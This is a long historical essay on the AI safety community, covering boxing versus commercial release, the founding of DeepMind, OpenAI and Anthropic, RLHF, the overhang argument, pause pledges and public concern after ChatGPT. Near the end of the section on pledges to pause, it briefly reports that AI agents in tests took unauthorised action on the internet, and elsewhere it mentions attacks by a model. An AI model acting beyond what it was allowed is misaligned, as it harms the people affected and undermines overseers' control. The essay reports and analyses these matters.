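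This is close to what happened, although Sotala and Yampolskiy expected financial markets to be among the first to exploit each advance, whereas the first mass market was for help with writing and programming. Their survey still listed boxing and oracles among the most promising ideas for the medium term, and cautiously recommended cheap, ready-made boxing software for teams that might build general AI without having planned to. Sotala remembers taking a harder line in online comments, asking why anyone bothered with arguments about escape when financial incentives made release inevitable. He could not find those comments again, so the milder published version is the one to rely on.

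Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser had posted a draft of the survey on LessWrong, and Muehlhauser was running MIRI at the time. When the finished version came out in 2013, the announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, noted that "a great many Less Wrongers" had commented on drafts. At least someone at the centre of the community had almost certainly come across the idea. But the passage on release takes up a few paragraphs of a 33-page journal paper that covers more than 250 other works.

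Sotala's later and clearer statements reached fewer people. His 2016 post on autonomy drew no comments on his own site. In the *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* thread on LessWrong, he asked a critic for fuller objections and learned that the critic had given the posts only "a brief read through". Sotala also posted the 2018 summary on LessWrong, where it got 45 points and four comments, and five later posts there link to it. After Gloor's post appeared in 2024, one reader complained that Sotala had hidden the argument in chapter 22 of a book. The reader had bought the book when it came out and read much of it without noticing the chapter. Sotala replied that he had also posted the chapter online.

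Comment counts are a crude measure, and some people reached the same conclusion independently of Sotala. Gwern called the economic case for agents the one "most commonly pointed out", although he may have added that phrase when revising his essay after 2016. Still, there is little sign that anybody changed their plans because of the argument before companies began to prove it right.

### Whether anyone could have known before GPT-2

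In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (May 2024), Gloor both blames the community for this miss and defends it. Gloor argues that release by default makes sense only once models are general enough to sell to everybody but still far from superhuman. People who expected AI to jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful had no reason to imagine years of such products. Gloor thinks it would have been asking a lot of anyone to single out today's path before GPT-2 appeared in 2019.

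Sotala partly agrees. He commented on the post that something like Gloor's scenario had always been one of his defaults, but without the culture of releasing models, because that requires "widely applicable pre-trained models". If AI enters the economy as separate trading programs, weapons and medical advisers, the natural response is to regulate each industry, but if a single model goes to every industry at once, it makes more sense to test the model before release. Someone who fully accepted Sotala's warning in 2016 might well have prepared for separate programs.

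The defence therefore excuses the failure to foresee what form release would take, but not the failure to foresee the motive for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not need a language model to see that owners would want to put a useful AI to work, because trading firms and armies were already doing so. The defence also holds only until somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when Gloor himself thinks a moment like ChatGPT's launch became foreseeable. He suggests testing a forecast by checking whether the world it describes is consistent. It would be inconsistent for companies to own useful general models and want profits, yet keep the models off the internet. From June 2020 the check was unnecessary, because OpenAI was taking customers. That left more than two years before ChatGPT in which to plan for wide release.

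### What an earlier start might have changed

Gloor's post suggests that expecting commercial release would have helped in two ways. The case for taking AI risk seriously would have been slightly stronger, because it would no longer have depended on an AI escaping from people determined to contain it. More importantly, work on industry-wide safety tests could have started sooner. Today each company runs its own tests in its own way. The likely result, as Karnofsky describes it on his blog, Cold Takes, is that developers make a system safe enough to sell and fix the problems that show up early, while strong incentives push them to deploy as fast as they can.

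Gloor had in mind a central set of tests for specified dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If a model showed one of these abilities, that would trigger a slowdown across the industry or the world. Companies would keep new models cut off from the internet and tighten their security until they had adequate safeguards. Boxing would then still be useful as a temporary measure for particular models.

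Such a rule would have been easiest to agree on in 2020, when one company was selling access to a model of this kind and few businesses relied on it. By late 2026, a pause would affect more than a billion users and investors who had committed hundreds of billions of dollars expecting further releases.

An early start might not have got that far. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned that there was no clear way to define a dangerous general AI, and they cited Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's view that speculative, long-term risks were unlikely to lead governments to regulate something so vague and so profitable. The staged release of GPT-2 was a small trial of voluntary restraint, and it depended on other researchers holding back too. Shevlane found that people who tried to limit the spread of AI models met resistance from fellow researchers and the field's institutions.

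Even Sotala had no remedy ready when a LessWrong reader asked him in 2018 what safety researchers could do about AIs that were dangerous without being all-powerful. He assumed that some measures would help, but wrote that "it feels hard to know what exactly they might be". He thought regulation might work if companies did start running their business on early general AI, but it would have to get many details right, and he did not know what they were. A few years of preparation could have supplied those details: which abilities to test for, how to measure them, and what result should stop a release.

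## Safety-minded founders and the race between companies

Many of the people who put these models on sale had gone into AI because they feared what it might do. The community's rough plan was to advance alignment research faster than AI capabilities, so that people would know how to control a powerful system before anyone built one. But people from the community, or close to it, helped found, fund and staff DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading companies in the race.

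### DeepMind, OpenAI and the 2017 grant

Shane Legg took part in LessWrong early on and gave talks about the risks of general AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* that by 2018 Legg had started two teams at DeepMind, a safety team and a secretive group trying to build general AI, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team".

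Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also helped provoke the company's first serious rival. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017) quotes an account of a meeting at Elon Musk's rocket factory. Musk, who had accepted Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments, said that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI went wrong. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. That December they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would make its work available to everyone. Altman said that many AIs, used by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check, but that nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful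 than the rest.

Scott Alexander objected within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The founders worried about who would use a superintelligence, but he doubted that anyone could. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who works faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead. If he publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used.

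Alexander granted that openness would make sense if takeoff were slow and AI easy to control, since it would stop any one owner from gaining too much power. But he thought this benefit too small to justify the risk. He had also heard from people in the field that competition was intensifying, and wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who wanted at least some safety research to happen at the forefront of AI development.

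Not everyone in the community agreed with him. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that it was divided on openness and that many people justifiably feared a few people controlling general AI. OpenAI's leaders soon accepted much of the objection to openness in private. In an early email, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that open-sourcing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He thought it would be fine to stop sharing the science later, and that sharing it helped with recruitment in the meantime. Less openness addressed the download problem, but DeepMind still had a competitor.

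In 2017 Open Philanthropy made what was then its largest grant, to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. Open Philanthropy hoped that Karnofsky would be a good influence; it did not think OpenAI was short of money.

Hoffman thought the grant was a mistake whether or not OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence. If it did, DeepMind would lose the comfortable lead that let it take time to check its work. If it did not, OpenAI would draw money, attention and talent away from alignment. He wrongly thought the second case was more likely. He had talked to many people in the community, who often tried to make the best case for OpenAI, but he found nobody who would say that they personally thought it had been a good idea as conceived.

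### Learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such choices into a training signal. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks one. After many such picks, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and a common formula turns the scores into a prediction:

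probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores predict a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a 2-point lead for A predicts 88%. If people prefer A only 60% of the time, training shrinks the lead to about 0.4. Once the reward model predicts well, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A limited number of human judgements can therefore shape far more answers than people could read. But the language model learns to write answers that score well, and these can be wrong, so engineers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

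For safety researchers, this was a partial answer to the old worry about wishes, because people no longer had to list everything they wanted. It was also meant as a first step. *What just happened?* recounts that around 2018 Christiano, Leike and their colleague Geoffrey Irving each had a plan for supervising AI whose work is too hard for a person to check. Irving planned to have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. The engineering began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments and then moved to language models.

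A product needed the same training. A raw language model continues a text, so it may follow a question with more questions, and feedback training teaches it to answer instead. OpenAI's paid raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this result probably overstates the gain, because the model had trained on the raters' own preferences. But Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail, later said of DeepMind's version that "you needed RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] to build a real chatbot".

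By 2021 a team at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers the team's leader, John Schulman, presenting the project as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared mainly about safety, though another OpenAI researcher says he told them at the time that it was obviously bad. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

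Christiano has argued that feedback training mattered less than this history implies, because ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe. He cites the raters' preferences and Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which by his account lacked feedback training and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". Bing's behavior alone is not enough to show how a chatbot carefully trained to imitate good conversations would have behaved.

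Irving, meanwhile, had moved to DeepMind. The company had paid little attention to OpenAI's language models because its leaders expected general AI to need a real or simulated body. Irving argued that language already contains what people have learned from having bodies. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback.

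### Anthropic's founding

Amodei defended building GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly on safety grounds. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he chose to build AI at all. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Since many others can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a great deal how each of them does it.

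Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment research. It argued that researchers once had a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, because no capable general system existed to study, but that language models had removed this excuse. Ngo considers this close to absurd, because the company was building Claude's predecessor in order to have something to align.

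Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. *What just happened?* credits the company for this restraint. One reader wondered whether the delay was a mistake, because Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's place in public life and the political influence that came with it.

### Ngo's charge and his own part

Ngo argues that alignment researchers did more than almost anyone to advance capability but achieved little on alignment, the opposite of what they had set out to do. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, but he concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

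He thinks reasoning about consequences made this easy, because someone who wants an exciting, well-paid job can nearly always find a scenario in which taking it helps. A favourite justification was that somebody else would build the technology anyway. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on chatbots in 2022, and each company's rivals included researchers from the same community who used the same justification.

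In *What just happened?*, Ngo also blames fear. He could find very few public discussions from before ChatGPT of whether the community should oppose the AI companies. He could find no criticism of OpenAI that Christiano, the community's most influential member there, published while working at the company. Ngo says he did no better himself. When he reread a 2020 post by Adam Shimi that asked whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the risk of an AI catastrophe, he discovered that he had given it a strong downvote. He thinks he did this because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and he is now horrified at "how sycophantic my past self was". He adds that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company.

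The vote was cast at the time, so it is better evidence than most recollections, but his motive for it is known only from his memory. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff supports his account of the general atmosphere. Around 2018, researchers who faced questions about extinction were told to dismiss such talk as science-fiction alarmism. The pressure came from middle managers, not senior leadership.

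Ngo had written that Amodei would not hold back even the scaling-law paper, but he withdrew the example after readers showed him that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months. He also softened his view of the feedback work after learning that Yudkowsky had praised one of the later papers for measuring how far the method could be pushed before it failed. Ngo said this moved him towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

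### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips not yet used to train AI. Some safety researchers argued that it was better to use these resources early, because otherwise someone would later use them all at once. Christiano, for instance, wrote that more investment in language-model agents now "will significantly slow down progress later".

Suppose that the largest training run the world's chips allow is 1 unit in year 0 and doubles every year. Models become good enough for realistic safety research at 64 units and dangerous at 1,024. (All these numbers are invented.)

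| What companies do | Research level | Danger level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all available chips from the start | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |
| Hold back until year 11, then use everything | Year 11 | Year 11 | Under a year |
| Use everything, and sales pay for more chips, so that supply quadruples yearly from year 6 | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |

Rushing brings dangerous systems a year sooner than holding back, but it leaves four years, instead of a few months, to study systems that are nearly dangerous. The argument depends on chip supply growing at the same rate whatever AI companies do.

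Ngo noticed that people picked whichever input they wanted to speed up, such as algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that some other input would hold progress back. He objects that it did not. *What just happened?* cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of the growth in real US output in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. He took this seriously until he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

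Defenders answer that two years is still better than a few months, and that a chip boom would have followed whenever the race began, and might have been steeper if the race had begun later. Many safety researchers now expect AI to speed up its own development through better software alone. Ngo thinks this ruins the argument, because a shortage of chips would no longer hold back progress. His critics reply that the process would still be slower with fewer chips.

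One reader who had found the argument for hurrying extremely convincing now thinks recent events count against it. If the boom had started four years later, four more years of ordinary chip improvements would not have made it much faster. By the usual rule of thumb, a chip's power doubles every two years, so chips would have been four times as powerful. According to the scaling laws, that would have reduced a language model's error only slightly. The argument was coherent, but it gave a weak reason to hurry.

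### What Ngo's critics say

Some readers replied that no special failure is needed to explain the outcome, because capability was easier to advance. Capability researchers had benchmarks for measuring progress and customers willing to pay, while alignment researchers had only weak models to study. There were also few alignment researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more people working on machine learning, and counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of 400. If no available strategy would have produced a better balance between capability and alignment, a bad balance does not prove that anybody chose badly. This argument is weaker for Ngo's main cases, in which safety researchers did the capability work themselves.

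The same readers thought that warnings about AI always draw in competitors. Anyone who persuades a rich man that general AI could decide the future also tells him that it is worth owning. Some listeners will discount the danger, and others will conclude that the safest course is to win the race. This describes Musk well, but it does not explain Open Philanthropy's grant or why researchers who already understood the danger took the jobs.

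Others say that the technology was coming regardless. One reader argued that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have continued without the community's help, though more slowly. The reader added that no heads of AI companies would then be on record warning of catastrophe, and anyone who raised the subject with a senator would look like a total outsider. Another estimated that the community had brought language models forward by two to four years at most. Ngo partly agrees, since he rejects Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced language models. But DeepMind, the most likely alternative, was slow to start until Irving arrived, and four years is a long time to people whose main complaint is that alignment needs more time.

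Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI that is hard to check, gave the fullest defence in the comments on *What just happened?*. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices, and that he should change course if they had made things worse, but he is not convinced they did. He argues that current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor, and that they are of some use on tasks without a checkable answer. He thinks none of this was guaranteed and that safety work probably contributed to it. He also thinks testing human feedback before debate was good science, because without that test nobody could have told what debate added.

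Marks hopes that each generation of models will help people make the next one safe enough. Ngo answers that much of the good news was luck, and that no measurement shows how close a model is to being able to take over, so the plan could seem to work until it failed. Another reader argues that companies will fix any fault that hurts sales, so safety researchers should work on the faults nobody can yet see clearly. Someone replies that a fault can be clear enough for a company to fix without being clear enough to persuade the world to stop AI development.

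Opinion on alignment has moved partly in Marks's direction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The attacks by Claude Mythos 5 are a reason not to rely on such estimates. In any case, the value of Anthropic's safety research is not an argument for racing. Marks himself thinks helping a favourite company go faster is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world.

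A member of a research group in Prague pointed to what the safety community rewards. In early 2023 the group saw several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down intermediate thoughts, and deliberately published none of them. It got almost no credit for this, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, won attention by joining OpenAI and then leaving, whereas someone who had refused to join would probably have gone unnoticed.

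### Pledges to pause

The companies made promises about racing. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a careful rival came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

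On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

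The executive's reason is the race Alexander described. If the careful company stops and the others do not, it loses its lead and another company builds the dangerous system anyway. But competitors were always likely to be close behind when a company neared a threshold, so a pledge that lapses in that situation offers little protection. GovAI does credit the companies' safety frameworks with a more lasting effect, as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

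Companies did pause some training later that year, at times they chose themselves. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the two companies had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in tests took unauthorised action on the internet. Cheng wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) that the major companies rarely agree on something so critical, but that other forces were still pushing them to speed up. In October Anthropic said that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with a rule on the pace of research. It planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

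On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause does not in itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally.

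## Public concern after ChatGPT

Outsiders asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt some of their training more than three years before they did. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter attracted a lot of press coverage and more than 30,000 signatures. The AI safety community had spent two decades trying to get people to worry about AI, but it had few plans for what to do if they did, and one of its best-known essays had argued that no clear signal to worry would ever come.

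### The fire alarm essay

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) based his argument on a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When two of the three people were actors pretending not to care, only 10% of the real students responded.

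If three people each have an independent 75% chance of reporting smoke, at least one will report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups reported it, which is about what one would expect if each person's chance had fallen to 15%. Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wanted to look panicky, so each student tried to appear calm while watching the others, who were doing the same.

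He argued that a fire alarm works by letting people leave a building without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to people who stay seated in a room filling with smoke because no one else reacts. Many said it was too early to work on alignment, which meant they were waiting for some later event before they started. He argued that every such event would be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Even inventors had missed the signs in their own fields. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said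 it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

He also proposed a test for readers who hesitate to act because of uncertainty, such as a 50% chance that general AI arrives within a certain number of years. The reader imagines that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If acting now then feels quite different, the reader's hesitation was about other people's opinions.

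Yudkowsky addressed most of the essay to people who might work on alignment, but he also made a forecast about the public. He wrote that there would be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI". Any general panic, he expected, would come by coincidence and rest on terrible reasoning, "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers". A reader who believed this had little reason to prepare leaflets, policy proposals or spokespeople. But Yudkowsky also credited Elon Musk's tweets about Bostrom's book with breaking open the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. He said that something similar could happen again, though he could not see how.

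A little over a year before ChatGPT appeared, Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, disagreed. Grace (2021) accepted for the sake of argument that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubted that they needed an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and the person surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. In another test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do.

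Grace argued that people usually respond to a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few brave individuals risk looking silly. Embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. She thought the community should look for ways to reduce the embarrassment and not assume that everyone else would do nothing until it was too late.

### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT let people who had never followed AI research try it for themselves. Gloor wrote in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* that this gave them a "visceral sense" of where the technology was heading, and that much of the community was underprepared for such a moment. The pause letter followed in March. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.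 Many leading AI scientists signed it.

Even critics acknowledged the change. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, but they began by observing that the risk of extinction from AI "went mainstream" that year. Leading publications had covered it, the British prime minister's office had raised it, and a White House strategy document had mentioned it.

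Yudkowsky was among those surprised. Soon after the pause letter, he wrote an article in Time magazine calling for a moratorium on further AI training runs. In an interview recorded the next day, he said he still thought governments were very unlikely to agree to one, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." He had based that assumption on the people he had been talking to.

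A survey soon provided better evidence. On 5 April, somebody linked to Schubert's 2016 post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* in a discussion of the results. According to the headline, 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI and 69% supported a six-month pause in AI development. People can be concerned about extinction without expecting it, and those who had just heard of the letter may not have held firm opinions on a pause. Still, the 69% figure is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a pause had no popular support.

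The interviewer suggested that Yudkowsky was asking for a halt too soon. GPT-4 was not dangerous, so people might feel he had cried wolf and pay less attention when a dangerous model appeared. Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor the people behind the letter had called existing models dangerous. He worried that if they waited for the next model, businesses would first build the current ones into everything, which would make a halt harder. Training methods would also keep improving, so a later limit on computing power would leave less time before models became dangerous.

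Publicly expressed opinion can shift quickly if embarrassment has been holding it back. In a hypothetical field of 100 privately worried researchers, one will speak up alone, a second will speak once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the second researcher instead needs to hear from two others first, nobody follows the first, and the field looks almost unanimously calm even though all 100 are still worried. A letter with thousands of signatures can start such a chain because it shows hesitant people that enough others have already spoken.

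ChatGPT also changed what some people believed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, became more concerned about the risks after they began to take general AI more seriously. So the surge in concern came partly from new opinions and partly from old ones that people now felt able to express. The letter and the survey don't show how much each contributed.

### Where the essay was wrong

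Yudkowsky had listed three things that would convince leading researchers that general AI was close: seeing how to build it with their current tools, finding that their own work no longer felt difficult, or encountering an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation". He treated the third as equivalent to already having general AI, so it would come too late to serve as a warning.

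Language models broke that equivalence because they could hold a good conversation years before they could do most other intellectual work. One reader commented on the essay that ChatGPT did seem pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it a general AI or whether the impression was wrong. MIRI's writers had made the same mistake about when machines would master language.

The forecast about panic also failed. The concern of 2023 followed real progress in AI rather than a film, and the most prominent statement was about extinction, the danger Yudkowsky cared about most. More broadly, he had expected people to stay roughly as uncertain as they were until very near the end. That now looks mistaken too, since general AI became a normal subject for newspapers and parliaments while the models were still fairly harmless.

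His narrower claim, that no event would produce general agreement, has held up better. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* says the pause letter exposed a conflict between those most concerned about AI's existing social effects and those most concerned about more powerful future systems. Yudkowsky's essay had predicted that, even near the end, heads of research groups would dismiss fears of catastrophe and point to "respectable" problems such as bias in loan-approval software. Gloor gives him credit on this point. By May 2024, many experts had changed their minds since ChatGPT, but people still disputed whether there was a consensus that general AI might come soon.

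People felt freer to voice concern, but they still did not agree on what to do. None of the leading companies stopped during the six months requested in the letter. In terms of the smoky room, many people had said that they smelled something, but they did not agree that it was time to leave. Grace's account fits these events better than Yudkowsky's, because concern grew through evidence and argument without a decisive alarm. But much of that concern arrived within a few months, faster than the gradual build-up she described.

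### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, had described a more general version of the community's mistake in a 2016 LessWrong post. He argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, which he called "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution, and the computer failures feared for the start of 2000, which programmers prevented with a lot of work.

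One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that people confuse forecasts with warnings. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do, and there is an 80% chance that they will. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. A 60% risk is then a fair warning of what could happen if nobody acts, but it is three times too high as a forecast.

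Schubert saw why people might blur this distinction on purpose. Everyone knows that somebody will do something, so a warning about what happens if nobody acts is easy to ignore. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening and may prompt people to prevent it. He added that optimistic predictions can also prove false, by leading people to do less, so he did not want his argument to make anyone work less on the largest risks.

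His readers had counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but its crew did not fill all the lifeboats. Another reader wanted a representative sample of old warnings, since anyone can pick cases that support either view. Schubert answered that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens. He only thought that people expect it more often than it occurs, and he added a list of conditions that make it more likely:

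- The disaster comes too fast for people to react.
- It is hard to see coming, or people doubt that it will happen.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns take priority, especially for voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's fast scenarios met the first two conditions. If an AI goes from obscurity to superintelligence in days, the public cannot respond, so it was reasonable to leave the public out. Once people expected gradual progress, with products anyone could use, the assumption needed a new justification, but many kept it without giving one.

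*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) traced what it called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" through the AI safety community's writing. Its clearest example is a 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which a malicious person uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert objected at the time that people understand oil spills, and that one spill does not usually make them fear a series of others. He argued that an attack made possible by a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

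Events soon supported Schubert. Barnett listed the two open letters, the hearings in Congress, the heavy press coverage and the first steps by governments, all within a year, before AI had done much harm and without a disaster such as an AI-made virus. Barnett also thought the timing showed that progress in language models, rather than the community's own campaigning, had caused the reaction.

A commenter on Barnett's post offered two explanations for the oversight. Many of the community's members in the San Francisco Bay Area were libertarians who thought governments were incompetent and therefore expected them to do nothing. Some had also taken the title of an old essay by Yudkowsky, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", as a reason to avoid politics altogether. Barnett, who said he broadly shared the libertarian background, found the first explanation puzzling. He thought distrust of government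 should have led people to expect hasty, badly designed rules for a frightening new technology, as he had.

### The argument over unpreparedness

In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years asked the community why nobody had prepared for public attention with media training, policy contacts and simple explanations for every kind of audience. Several posts about how to persuade the rest of the world had appeared in April alone, and this work seemed to be starting from scratch.

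Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was one person who had prepared. He said that in 2022 he had come to expect a flood of interest. He had long thought that Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine once models did well enough on MMLU, an exam-style test he had helped create, and scores seemed likely to reach that level in 2023. Before ChatGPT came out, he had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

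Hendrycks therefore cut back his technical research and turned to outreach. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk and began a textbook for non-specialists. He finished a paper for a general audience on how natural selection might favour AIs over humans, then held it back for months to release it around the same time as GPT-4. His reasons for expecting the surge are known only from what he wrote afterwards. But he had changed his plans before it came, and when it did, his organisation was able to gather the signatures for the statement on extinction.

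Another researcher in the thread, who worked at an AI company's lab, had believed for at least a couple of years that alignment would become a mainstream subject and that the quality of the debate would then fall. He did not think he could improve the public debate, so he planned to advise people who made important decisions. He had assumed the community would gradually ask for more as more people were convinced. The sudden change surprised him, and he wished the community had prepared some "huge asks".

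Having proposals ready matters because public attention does not last. A community that builds support slowly can begin with modest requests and learn from the response. When support arrives within a few months, the first proposals available are the ones considered, and their drafters have had little time to work out how to enforce them or what should happen when a pause ends.

Several participants thought the criticism was unfair. The community had been tiny, and most of its members were technical people with no particular talent for outreach. Some had nevertheless done outreach for years. Rob Miles had made videos about AI safety since 2017, Kelsey Piper had written about it for Vox since 2018, and Jason Matheny had founded a policy research centre that year. Any detailed media plan would have gone out of date within a couple of years, and for fifteen years nothing had suggested that the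 public would suddenly care.

Another participant wrote, "I reject the premise," and argued that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT. Newspapers were sympathetic, top researchers had signed the statement and the British government was paying for safety research. This was despite the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had supported work on AI risk. The participant credited twenty years of groundwork by the community, which seems to contradict Barnett. Both may be partly right. The timing suggests that language models drew the public's attention, and the argument about extinction that people then heard came largely from the community.

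Another participant in the same thread said the community had never discussed the possibility that the Overton window might shift suddenly. The organiser of a volunteer project that explains AI safety to beginners wrote that the community had far more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach a wide audience. If he is right, the community was unprepared partly because of its own advice. These are individual recollections, but Yudkowsky's remark about popular support suggests the same.

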